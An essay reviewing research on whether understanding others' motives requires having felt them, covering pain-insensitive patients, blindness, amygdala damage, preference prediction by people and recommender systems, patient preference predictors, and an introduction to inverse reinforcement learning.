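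The more empathic patients, as measured by a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions, tended to see more pain in both the faces and the accidents. There was no such connection in the comparison group. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people do not need normal experience of pain to perceive it in others or empathise with it, but that without this experience they may greatly underestimate it unless they are unusually empathic.

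Three years later Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people while showing them pictures of injuries and of faces in pain. In people who feel pain, the anterior insula responds to other people's pain as well as their own, as in Singer's experiment, and so does the anterior mid-cingulate cortex. If these regions respond because observers replay their own pain, they should not have responded in the patients. They responded similarly in both groups. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* quotes Danziger as saying that the team had expected a huge difference between the groups and saw the contrary.

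Jarrett (2009) explains in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that these regions also respond to grief and social exclusion, so their activity may reflect how distressing a sight is rather than pain in particular. Among the patients only, people with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline brain regions that help in taking another person's perspective. Danziger suggests that the patients relate the injuries to their own emotional pain, and says of this process, "It's far from automatic." If so, they are doing something like what Hume described with the missing shade of blue, since they have never felt the pain of a broken leg but have felt other very unpleasant things.

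Researchers have also dulled the pain of people who normally feel it, to see whether this makes them less sensitive to the pain of others. The results conflict. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, people showed weaker brain responses to others' pain after hypnosis had reduced their own. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, researchers gave 45 people a fake painkilling gel that made their right hands less sensitive. They predicted that these people would feel less empathy for injuries to right hands than to left hands, but found no difference. Hypnosis may have made people less attentive or less easily upset in general, which a gel on one hand would not do.

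More experience of pain does not necessarily make people more attentive to it in others. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, people with complete spinal cord injuries scored lower than healthy people on questions about taking others' perspectives and feeling concern for them. The researchers attribute this partly to the chronic pain many of the injured participants live with.

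### Mirror neurons and bodies that cannot imitate

The idea that observers replay other people's states owes much of its popularity to mirror neurons. In the 1990s Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues in Parma discovered these brain cells in macaque monkeys. They are active both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. Vittorio Gallese, who helped discover them, proposed with Goldman in 1998 that they were connected with simulation. According to Rizzolatti's "direct-matching" hypothesis, seeing a movement automatically activates the observer's own plan for making it. The observer understands the movement without inference because they know what they are doing when they move that way.

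If people normally recognise actions by simulating the movements themselves, those who have never been able to make a movement should be worse at recognising it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. These people recognised mimed actions, such as playing the guitar, as well as anyone else. Results were mixed for animations that showed the actor only as 12 moving dots of light, and the researchers at first concluded that people can interpret even these without simulation.

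Vannuscorps and Caramazza later changed their minds. For *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they tested three more people, one of whom also had no legs, and compared all eight with 27 people with typical limbs.

| Actions recognised out of 20 | Born without typical arms | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Arm actions shown as dots (median) | 10 | 14 |
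| Other actions shown as dots (median) | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions mimed on video (mean) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The first two rows leave out the person without legs, who did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of dot animation. Never having had arms made no difference when the actions were easy to see, but it made a fairly large one when only dots were visible. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description. If that fails, silently imitating the movement may keep it in memory for longer, giving them more time to identify it.

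Studies of facial expressions have led to a similar disagreement. People with Möbius syndrome are born with partly or completely paralysed faces, so they cannot imitate a smile or a frown. Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, gave 11 of them five difficult tests, including recognising expressions shown for 150 milliseconds and telling real smiles from fake ones. Two did about as well on all five tests as a comparison group of 25 highly educated young adults, and made the same kinds of mistake. One of the two had among the most severe paralysis of the 11.

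The other nine did worse on at least one test. But seven of them did just as badly at recognising whose face they saw or at hearing emotion in a voice, and neither task should require a mobile face. Möbius syndrome often affects eyesight and other abilities, which could explain the low scores. Two people are enough to show that someone can read expressions without imitating them, though not that most people do it that way.

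In *Facial palsy reveals the sensorimotor contribution to facial-emotion recognition*, Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2026) measured how much facial movement remained in 15 people with Möbius syndrome and 19 people whose faces had become paralysed later in life. In both groups, people who could move their faces more were better at recognising spontaneous, ambiguous expressions (correlations of 0.64 and 0.60). For clear expressions posed by actors, the link was firm only in people paralysed from birth. Sessa and colleagues conclude that moving one's own face early in life helps a child learn what expressions look like, and that adults rely on imitation when an expression is hard to read.

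Neither group of patients was less accurate on average than a matched comparison group, although people with normal facial movement should do best if facial movement helps. Sessa and colleagues answer that the expressions were still clear enough for most people to recognise by sight, and that patients did worse in an older set of data with much more ambiguous faces. They also found that depression and autistic traits did not explain the correlations. The groups were so small, however, that it would be unwise to rely on the exact pattern.

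These experiments are about naming actions and expressions, which is quite different from knowing motives. Even if the direct-matching hypothesis were true, matching the woman's hand movement as she picks up a packet would not reveal whether the cigarettes are for her or for a friend.

### Blind people's knowledge of sight

To predict what other people will do, it often helps to know what they can see. A person blind from birth can still work out that a neighbour across the road will see a woman leave a shop but won't hear what she says to the shopkeeper. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* describes two ways blindness from birth might hinder theory of mind. Blind children cannot watch people's faces and movements, and they have no visual experience of their own to use as a model for other people's.

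Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe (2009) scanned the brains of adults blind from birth while they listened to stories. In some, a character came to believe something by seeing it, and in others by hearing it. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* reports that blind and sighted adults used the same brain regions to think about other minds, including the temporo-parietal junction. Stories about seeing produced similar activity in both groups. *Social cognition in the blind brain*, which combines the results of many scanning studies, found no region that both blind and sighted people consistently used when thinking about others. But it covers how people represent others in general, so it doesn't directly contradict a finding about beliefs.

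Blind people's knowledge of sight is more informative than where their brains process it. In 2019 Bedny, Saxe and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar verbs such as "peek", "stare" and "glimmer" are in meaning. The two groups gave much the same answers, agreeing, for example, that peeking is briefer than staring. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people judged the similarity of colours from their names. The similarities showed up in a brain region that processes visible colour in sighted people, and in regions related to language in blind people. The blind participants had apparently learned from conversation how colours relate to each other, as Mary could have in her room.

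Studies conflict on whether children born with visual impairments are delayed in understanding other people's minds. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of false-belief tests given to 116 children aged seven to ten. The 23 totally blind children scored lower than the 60 sighted children, the 33 legally blind children scored in between, and the size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found no delay when the tests were verbal, although it notes that many of the children were old enough to have caught up. If there is a delay, it may have the same cause as the delay in deaf children with hearing parents, who also get less information about other people.

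### A woman without fear

The patient known as S.M. lost her amygdala, a brain structure important for fear, to a rare disease. *The human amygdala and the induction and experience of fear* (2011) describes how researchers showed her live snakes and spiders, took her through a haunted house and played her frightening films. She showed no fear and reported almost none. She also has trouble recognising fear in photographs of faces, though not most other emotions. Her case appears to fit the third premise, since the emotion she has trouble recognising in others is one she barely seems to feel.

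A simpler explanation is that S.M. does not spontaneously look at the eyes of a face, as *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (Adolphs, Gosselin and colleagues, 2005) found by tracking her gaze. This matters most for fear because widened eyes are its most distinctive feature (Barrett, 2018, *Seeing Fear*). When the researchers told S.M. to look at the eyes, she recognised fearful faces as well as other people do. The instruction could hardly have taught her what fear feels like, so she evidently did not need to feel it to recognise it.

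Other findings count against the idea that SM lacks the concept of fear. In *Fear and the Human Amygdala*, Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues found that her verbal knowledge of fear was largely intact. *Patient SM*, an online companion to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, reports that she can recognise fear from people's posture and voices. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that about half of the known patients with amygdala damage recognise fearful faces normally.

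S.M. is not entirely without fear. In a later experiment, she and two other patients with similar damage inhaled air rich in carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), the patients gasped, tried to tear off their masks and called the feeling "panic", although they said it was completely new to them. They seem to have recognised in themselves a state they had previously known mainly from other people.

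S.M.'s case suggests that a motive may help by guiding attention. People who feel fear look at others' eyes without being told to, perhaps because their own sense of danger directs their attention there. An observer without that motive may know what fear looks like and still miss it by looking in the wrong place. Telling S.M. to look at the eyes made up for this, but someone first had to work out what to tell her.

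### Different minds, and indifferent ones

If people understand others by using themselves as a model, they should find it hardest to understand those whose minds work differently, and the difficulty should go both ways. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that this happens between autistic and non-autistic people, and called it the double empathy problem. Psychologists had mostly described autistic people as bad at understanding others. Milton replied that non-autistic people are also bad at understanding autistic people, but that nobody counts this as a deficit because non-autistic people are the majority.

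There is some evidence for this. Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016) asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move triangles around to represent interactions such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers found it harder to identify the interaction when an autistic person had made the animation.

In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested 72 adults in chains of eight. A researcher told the first person a story, and each person retold it to the next. Chains of autistic people preserved the details as well as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. But when Crompton's team repeated the experiment with 311 people, in a study published in 2025, mixed chains did as well as the others. The larger study still counts against the view that autistic people are simply poor at communicating. It also removes one of the best reasons for thinking that people need similar minds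 to understand each other, at least when passing on a story. Neither study tested whether people could work out each other's motives.

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and a tendency to manipulate people. Some evidence supports the common view that psychopaths know very well what others feel but do not care. James Blair and colleagues (1996) asked psychopathic and other prisoners to explain, for example, why a character in a story had lied or been sarcastic, and the psychopathic prisoners did no worse than the others.

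*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* reports that psychopaths feel less fear than other people and are worse at recognising it in faces, bodies and voices. Patients with amygdala damage show a similar pattern. Psychopaths may have trouble recognising fear because they seldom feel it, but attention may also be part of the reason. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* found that men in the general population with more of these traits looked less at the eyes of emotional faces.

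Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men films of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. Brain regions that respond when a person is touched or feels an emotion were less active in the offenders. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, most of this difference disappeared. Apparently the offenders could share other people's states to some extent, but did so only when asked.

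An observer can understand someone's motives without caring about that person, so understanding alone does not ensure that the observer will help. Someone who knew exactly how a smoker's craving worked could use this knowledge to help her quit or to sell her more cigarettes.

### Learning from people who feel

All of these people lack only a small part of human experience. Those who cannot feel pain have been thirsty, bereaved and embarrassed, and S.M. has been angry and sad. Each can compare the state they lack with others they know. Danziger thinks his patients rely on this comparison, and if he is right, their success is weak evidence that an observer with no feelings could do the same. Psychologists have no one to study who has never felt any motive, but such a person would be like someone trying to imagine the missing shade of blue without ever having seen a colour.

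They also grew up among people who do have the experience. Parents of a child who feels no pain have to teach the child which injuries are dangerous, and a blind child hears people talk about looking, hiding and showing. In 1690 John Locke described a blind man who had decided that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. The man had evidently gathered from others that scarlet is a striking colour. Learning of this sort does not require having felt anything, so an observer without human motives might be able to learn the same way from what people say and write.

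It has limits, though, as the silent accident clips show. The patients did well when people who feel pain had described an event or visibly reacted to it, and less well when they had to judge an injury without such help. An observer that relied on testimony might likewise do well with common motives, which people often discuss, and less well with motives they seldom mention or are ashamed of. The woman may talk freely about her cravings but never tell anyone that she goes to the shop because she is lonely.

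## How well people predict each other's preferences, compared with statistical methods

If having human motives makes people good judges of what others want, they should predict each other's preferences well. A friend of the woman who buys cigarettes has also been tempted and lonely, and can imagine being in her place. Statistical methods predict preferences from records of what many people chose or said. Researchers have compared people's predictions with statistical ones for preferences on matters ranging from jokes to medical treatment.

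### Taking another person's perspective

In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) asked 336 people to guess the results of experiments on understanding others. About two thirds expected participants who imagined themselves in the other person's position to do better than those who did not. The researchers then ran 25 such experiments.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers from pictures or videos. Some named emotions from faces, postures or eyes, and others tried to spot fake smiles or lies. The researchers told one group to imagine being the person they saw and gave another group no special instructions. The first group took longer and reported more effort, but was slightly less accurate (*d* = −0.26, a difference of about a quarter of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary).

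The next nine experiments were mostly about preferences and opinions. Couples predicted how much their partners liked activities such as bowling and doing the dishes. Strangers who had just met predicted each other's taste in films, jokes and art. The instruction to take the other person's perspective did not help here either, making predictions a little worse on one measure of accuracy and making no clear difference on two others. Over all 25 experiments the effect was *d* = −0.23, so the average person given the instruction did worse than roughly 59% of those not given it.

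In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how far the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if living it themselves. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about either all of the statements or half of them.

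| What the predictor did first | Correlation with partner's answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 0.65 and 0.66 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about everything | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Hearing the answers unsurprisingly helped the predictors, although they still had to turn a conversation into numbers. Oddly, it made little difference to their confidence. Those who had asked about only half of the statements did better on that half and no better than anyone else on the rest.

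These experiments test whether deliberate effort improves predictions, and it seems not to. They don't show that being human is no help, because the people without instructions were human too and may have been imagining themselves in the other person's place anyway, as simulation theorists would expect. But being human was clearly not enough to predict a stranger's opinions well. In one of the earlier experiments, people without special instructions predicted opinions on a similar list, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with a partner's answers and only 0.07 with a stranger's. They knew more about their partners and may also have shared more opinions with them.

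### Using one's own taste as evidence

A person who knows nothing about a stranger's taste in films can still guess that the stranger will share their own. Psychologists call this projection, and for a long time treated it mainly as a mistake. Ross, Greene and House, in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), found that people who gave a particular response thought it was more common than people who gave a different one did. In their best-known study, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign, and both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most others would make the same choice they had.

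The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that both groups could be reasoning well. Suppose nobody has any idea how many people like a new snack, so that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If *k* of the *n* people who have tried it like it, the best estimate of the share who would like it is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Before anyone has tried something, the estimated share of people who will like it is 1/2. Someone who tries it and likes it has a sample of one person, and should raise the estimate to 2/3. Someone who tries it and dislikes it should lower the estimate to 1/3. Their estimates now differ by 33 percentage points, and each thinks their own reaction is the more common one, but neither has made an error. Later experiments found that people do make the error of giving their own reaction more weight than a stranger's.

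Projection should work even better for predicting people similar to oneself. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their fellow graduate students or their own spouse. He calculated how much weight each person should have given to their own attitudes. Of those predicting consumers, 63% had projected too much, compared with 24% of those predicting a spouse and 16% of those predicting fellow students. Overall, 65% of participants would have been more accurate if they had projected more. Participants had other information about the people they were predicting, but found it hard to pick out what was relevant and use it consistently.

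This may help explain why taking the other person's perspective did so little for couples. Perspective-taking tends to make people rely less on their own views, which are a useful guide if the other person mostly agrees with them. When Eyal and colleagues told some participants to assume that the other person saw everything as they did, this did not significantly reduce their accuracy.

People can use their own tastes to predict what others like, which an observer without human tastes cannot do. But by Dawes's reasoning, a person's own taste is only as informative as one other person's answer, which an observer can get by asking. Suppose 70% of people like a certain film. People who assume that a stranger shares their opinion will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An observer that has never enjoyed a film but knows the 70% figure can always guess that the stranger likes it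 and be right 70% of the time.

### Hunger, pain and craving

People also project their current feelings onto others. The economist George Loewenstein calls hunger, pain, fear and craving "hot" states, and has argued that people in a calm, "cold" state underestimate how much a hot state changes what a person wants. In 2003 he and Leaf Van Boven asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised, and so were probably thirsty, were more likely than those about to exercise to say thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger.

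Fear of embarrassment has a similar effect. In *The illusion of courage in social predictions* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning, 2005), people overestimated how willing others would be to mime or dance in front of an audience for money. They overestimated it more when the choice was hypothetical than when they actually had to decide whether to perform. Van Boven and colleagues conclude that people first predict what they would do in the other person's emotional situation, then adjust for differences between the two of them. If they mispredict their own reaction, they adjust from a mistaken starting point.

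People often mispredict their own reactions, even to states they know well. Michael Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) asked smokers how much money they would want to delay smoking at a later session, when they would be craving a cigarette. Smokers who were not craving one when they answered underestimated how much they would want, but those who were already craving one did not. In a 1984 study of childbirth, many women who had planned to avoid anaesthesia, including some who had given birth before, asked for it during labour. A month later, they again preferred to avoid it.

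This is a problem for the view that an observer must have felt a motive to understand it. The smokers had felt craving thousands of times, perhaps that same morning, and still misjudged it once it had passed. Feeling it while making the prediction helped. A friend of the woman who used to smoke is therefore in a weaker position than it seems, since the friend has to judge her evenings while not craving a cigarette. A friend who is desperate for a cigarette can probably say how badly a smoker wants one, but may be a poor judge of how she will feel about it next year.

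An observer that doesn't experience hot states such as craving can't work out how strong they are by imagining them. It would need a record of what smokers asked for while they were craving, such as the sums of money that Sayette's participants named.

### A stranger's report

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested how useful a single report of this kind can be in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). In one experiment, 25 female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. According to Time, some of them saw his photograph and a short profile giving his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and food. The others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her own speed date with him.

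The women who saw only the number predicted more accurately. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them. Those who knew only how someone else had reacted again did better than those who had information about the event itself. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the gain in accuracy at 30 to 60%. Participants and independent judges had expected the opposite.

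The women who saw the profile were predicting their own feelings, knew their own tastes, and had presumably met many men. Even so, a stranger's rating helped them predict their enjoyment more accurately than imagining the date did. A machine with no experience of enjoyment could have predicted it at least as accurately as they did from the profile by repeating that rating.

The number was useful because women of about the same age at the same university tend to react to the same man in similar ways. Where tastes differ more, as with raw broccoli or religious music, a random stranger's report would be less useful, and the observer would need to find a stranger whose tastes match those of the person being predicted.

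### How a recommender system finds the right strangers

Recommender systems, which shops and streaming services use to suggest products and films, predict people's preferences automatically. MIT News describes the standard method, collaborative filtering. The system first scores every other user on how closely their past ratings match yours. It then predicts your rating of something new by averaging their ratings of it, giving more weight to the users who match you best.

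Suppose the woman and three other people have said whether they find four jokes funny, and the system has to predict her reaction to a fifth.

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 | Matches with her | Joke 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | yes | no | yes | yes | | ? |
| Ana | yes | no | yes | yes | 4 | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | no | yes | 1 | no |
| Carla | yes | no | no | no | 2 | no |

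Only one of the three liked the fifth joke, so a simple vote would predict that the woman won't. But Ana agreed with her on all four of the others. If the number of matches is each person's weight, the weighted share who liked the joke is

4 / (4 + 1 + 2) ≈ 57%,

and the system predicts that she will find it funny. It has no information about what the joke says. In a way the system is projecting, but it projects Ana's taste onto the woman instead of its own.

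Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, compared a recommender system with people at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. They chose jokes because people should have an advantage there, since they can understand a joke, find it funny and remember what a friend has laughed at before. One of the experiments, described by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in Valley News, involved 61 pairs of visitors to a museum in Chicago, most of them friends or relatives. Each person rated 12 jokes, then saw four of their companion's ratings and predicted the other eight. The system used the same four ratings and a statistical model of how 454 people had rated the jokes.

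Yeomans and colleagues found that visitors predicted their companions' ratings of the jokes fairly well, but that the system outperformed strangers, friends and family. The system had data on how hundreds of people had rated those exact jokes, and the visitors did not, so the study did not purely compare human understanding with a machine that had none. A visitor who had the same ratings and did the same calculations could have predicted as well. Still, the result shows that the ratings were more useful for this task than years of friendship and a human sense of humour.

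People did not want to rely on the recommender system, partly because they thought they understood better how a human makes a recommendation. They may have had another good reason to be wary. *Recommendation as Generalization* cites research in which even complete strangers did better than automated systems at recommending things to people with unusual tastes. If nobody in the system's data has tastes like the user's, the system has no similar person's preferences to rely on, but a human can at least ask the user what they see in the things they like.

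### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

If a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors in many countries ask a surrogate, either a relative or someone the patient has named, to make the choice the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. In these studies, patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and their surrogates predicted their answers. Across nearly 20,000 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

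Surrogates' 68% accuracy is less impressive if most patients want the same thing. If 68% of patients wanted a certain treatment, someone who had never met them could match that accuracy by guessing "yes" for everyone. Some of the surrogates' errors seem to come from projecting their own preferences. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues reported in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own treatment wishes than to the patients'.

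The review also found that surrogates were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Asking helped the couples in the experiment a lot, but they had discussed the exact statements a few minutes earlier and improved only on those. A family that has once talked about "not being kept alive by machines" may never have discussed a feeding tube after a stroke.

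In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, which they called a patient preference predictor. Under the plan, as described in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A model would then use whatever is known about an unconscious patient to estimate how likely the patient is to want each treatment.

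The first working version based on machine learning appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts alone, another on information that a hospital is likely to have, and a third on data that also included personal preferences. All three, even the one that used only demographic facts, were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best reached 70.6%. That is only slightly above the 68% in the older review, but the review covered different people and scenarios, so the comparison with the partners is better evidence. The study tested predictions on only one yes-or-no question.

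Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing and other personal data so that it answers as the patient would. There is still little evidence that this would work for medical choices. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 synthetic cancer patients, who each made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* reports that such models were about 70% accurate for average choices in earlier work, and treats it as an open question whether they can predict individuals who differ from the average. It also uses synthetic patients, whose choices come from a statistical model of real people's answers. A language model that predicts these choices has found the pattern in the statistical model, which may be simpler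 than the pattern in a frightened person's decisions.

### Objections to preference predictors

Some ethicists think that even an accurate prediction uses the wrong kind of information if it is based on other people's answers. A model might predict that a patient would refuse resuscitation from the fact that most widowed women of 85 do, without taking any of the patient's own reasons into account. Earp's proposal is meant to address this objection by using personal data. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest that predictors could also help doctors judge what would be in the patient's best interests. Using impersonal information seems less objectionable there, since doctors already rely on statistics about other patients to judge whether a treatment will help.

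The philosophers Georg Starke and Ralf Jox objected that a language model could not understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. They think such understanding comes from knowing the person and their story. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that this depends on what "understand" means. If understanding requires a subjective sense of grasping how things fit together, language models are unlikely to have it, but many theorists use the word in a way that does not require consciousness. They add that patients may not have formed all of their preferences by reasoning. The objection is stronger as a claim about respect than about accuracy, and Starke and Jox later helped build the Swiss predictor.

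Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the patient's messages and posts contain relevant evidence of what they wanted, the family can read it directly, in context, and that if they don't, a personalised predictor will produce something plausible that reflects what people in general want. This seems right for the clear cases. But a patient may have left hundreds of faint clues, none of which settles the question, and Hoch's participants had trouble using scattered information like this. A model might combine the clues better than a grieving relative could. Experiments could show whether it does, but so far they have not.

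Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that people could use the model while they are still well to draft instructions for their future care, then correct whatever it got wrong. This would avoid much of the dispute. The final document would contain people's own decisions, and the corrections would show how accurate the model was.

An unconscious patient can't confirm whether a prediction was right, so researchers have to test predictors on people who can still answer, and those people may change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that would have been hard to predict. The model also predicts only what a patient would have decided, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes from the moral claim that others should act on that decision.

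### Whose experience the data contain

All of these methods depend on data from people's felt experience, even though the predictor does not need to have had that experience. The joke recommender depends on hundreds of people having laughed or failed to laugh, and Gilbert's number was useful because a woman had been on the date and knew whether she had enjoyed it. Collaborative filtering cannot predict who will like a new joke that nobody has heard, while a person can read it and see whether they smile.

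The data also contain the mistakes of the people who supplied them. Most people who answer surveys about resuscitation are not dying at the time. If people who are calm and free of pain misjudge what they would want in pain or fear, a model trained on their answers will reproduce the error, and testing it against other people's survey answers won't reveal the problem. Asking patients who are in that condition would help, if they can reply.

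People have never rated most of what they want. The woman has never scored her evenings from 1 to 100, but an observer could have recorded what she did on each of the hundred evenings she walked past the shop.

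## How inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of the situations someone was in and what they did in each, along with a description of what each action leads to. It needs no ratings. From this information it computes a reward function that would explain the behaviour. The function gives a numerical score to each situation and action.

### Decisions as a mathematical process

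IRL researchers usually describe a person's choices as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states, *s*, are the situations the person can be in, and the actions, *a*, are what they can do there. The transition probabilities, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*), gives the immediate value of each action in each state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and each step lasts a day, a reward tomorrow counts for 90% of the same reward today, and a reward the day after counts for 81%.

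For the woman who passes the shop, the actions are buying cigarettes and walking on. The state might include whether it is raining and whether she has cigarettes left at home. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. Anything in the past that still matters, such as how long she has gone without smoking, must therefore be part of the state.

A policy is a rule stating what she does in each state, or how likely she is to do it. To find the full value of an action, one adds its immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows:

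*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′).

Here *V*(*s*′) is the total she can expect from state *s*′ onwards if she chooses well, and the sum covers every state the action could lead to. Suppose buying is worth 3 to her tonight and walking on is worth 0, but buying will leave her with a cough. From tomorrow onwards, life is worth 6 with the cough and 10 without it. The full value of buying is then 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4, and that of walking on is 0.9 × 10 = 9. She would do better to walk on, although buying is worth more tonight.

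Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour. A programmer gives a chess program 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the program finds a good policy by trial and error. Rewards are harder to specify for a robot that scrambles eggs, because there is no obvious formula for how well it has done. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed working from behaviour to rewards instead. The task is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of its environment.

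Andrew Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed policy was optimal and described every reward function that would make it optimal. A reward function qualifies if, in every state, the person's action has an expected long-term reward at least as high as any alternative. Many reward functions meet this condition. One that assigns zero to everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

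Ng and Russell therefore had to choose among candidate reward functions, and preferred those that made the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by a wide margin. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the same answer as assuming beforehand that most situations have rewards close to zero. That may be reasonable for a robot looking for an exit, but it is an assumption about what the agent wants that does not come from the observed behaviour.

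The woman's record is also hard to explain if we assume she always takes the best action. If the state was the same on all 100 evenings, she could then have bought on some and walked by on others only if the two actions were worth exactly the same to her.

### Allowing for mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir let the person make mistakes. They assume that better actions are exponentially more likely:

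*P*(*a* | *s*) = *e*<sup>β*Q*(*s*, *a*)</sup> / Σ *e*<sup>β*Q*(*s*, *a*′)</sup>,

where the sum covers all the actions *a*′ available in that state. AI researchers call this assumption Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best action. In between, mistakes are random, and costly ones are rarer than cheap ones.

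The woman bought cigarettes on 80 evenings and walked on by on 20, so her odds of buying were 4 to 1. Dividing the formula for buying by the formula for walking on gives

β × (*Q*<sub>buy</sub> − *Q*<sub>walk</sub>) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

If β is 1, buying is worth 1.39 more to her than walking on. If β is 2, it is worth only 0.69 more, because a more reliable chooser needs a smaller difference in value to produce the same purchases. Both answers fit the 100 evenings equally well. This ambiguity would matter little by itself, because the unit of reward is arbitrary, but we can be uncertain about a real person's rationality in ways that no single number captures.

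Ramachandran and Amir give each candidate reward function a prior probability instead of looking for a single one. They update each probability with Bayes' theorem, multiplying it by how likely that candidate makes the observed actions. Suppose β is 1 and an observer considers three candidates, equally likely at the start. The woman then buys on two evenings and walks past on the third.

| Value of buying compared with walking on | Chance of buying each evening | Probability after three evenings |
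|---|---|---|
| 1.39 higher | 80% | 45% |
| The same | 50% | 44% |
| 1.39 lower | 20% | 11% |

Three evenings of data hardly distinguish the first two possibilities. Over all 100 evenings, the record is more than 200 million times as likely under the first as under the second, which is enough to outweigh almost any prior that favoured the second. But this observer cannot infer a possibility that was not on the list, however much data it has.

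*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives a similar formula in a different way. It looks for probabilities that match certain averages in the record and are otherwise spread as evenly as possible, as measured by entropy. For the woman, the only average to match is 0.8 purchases per evening, and the weight on buying is again ln 4.

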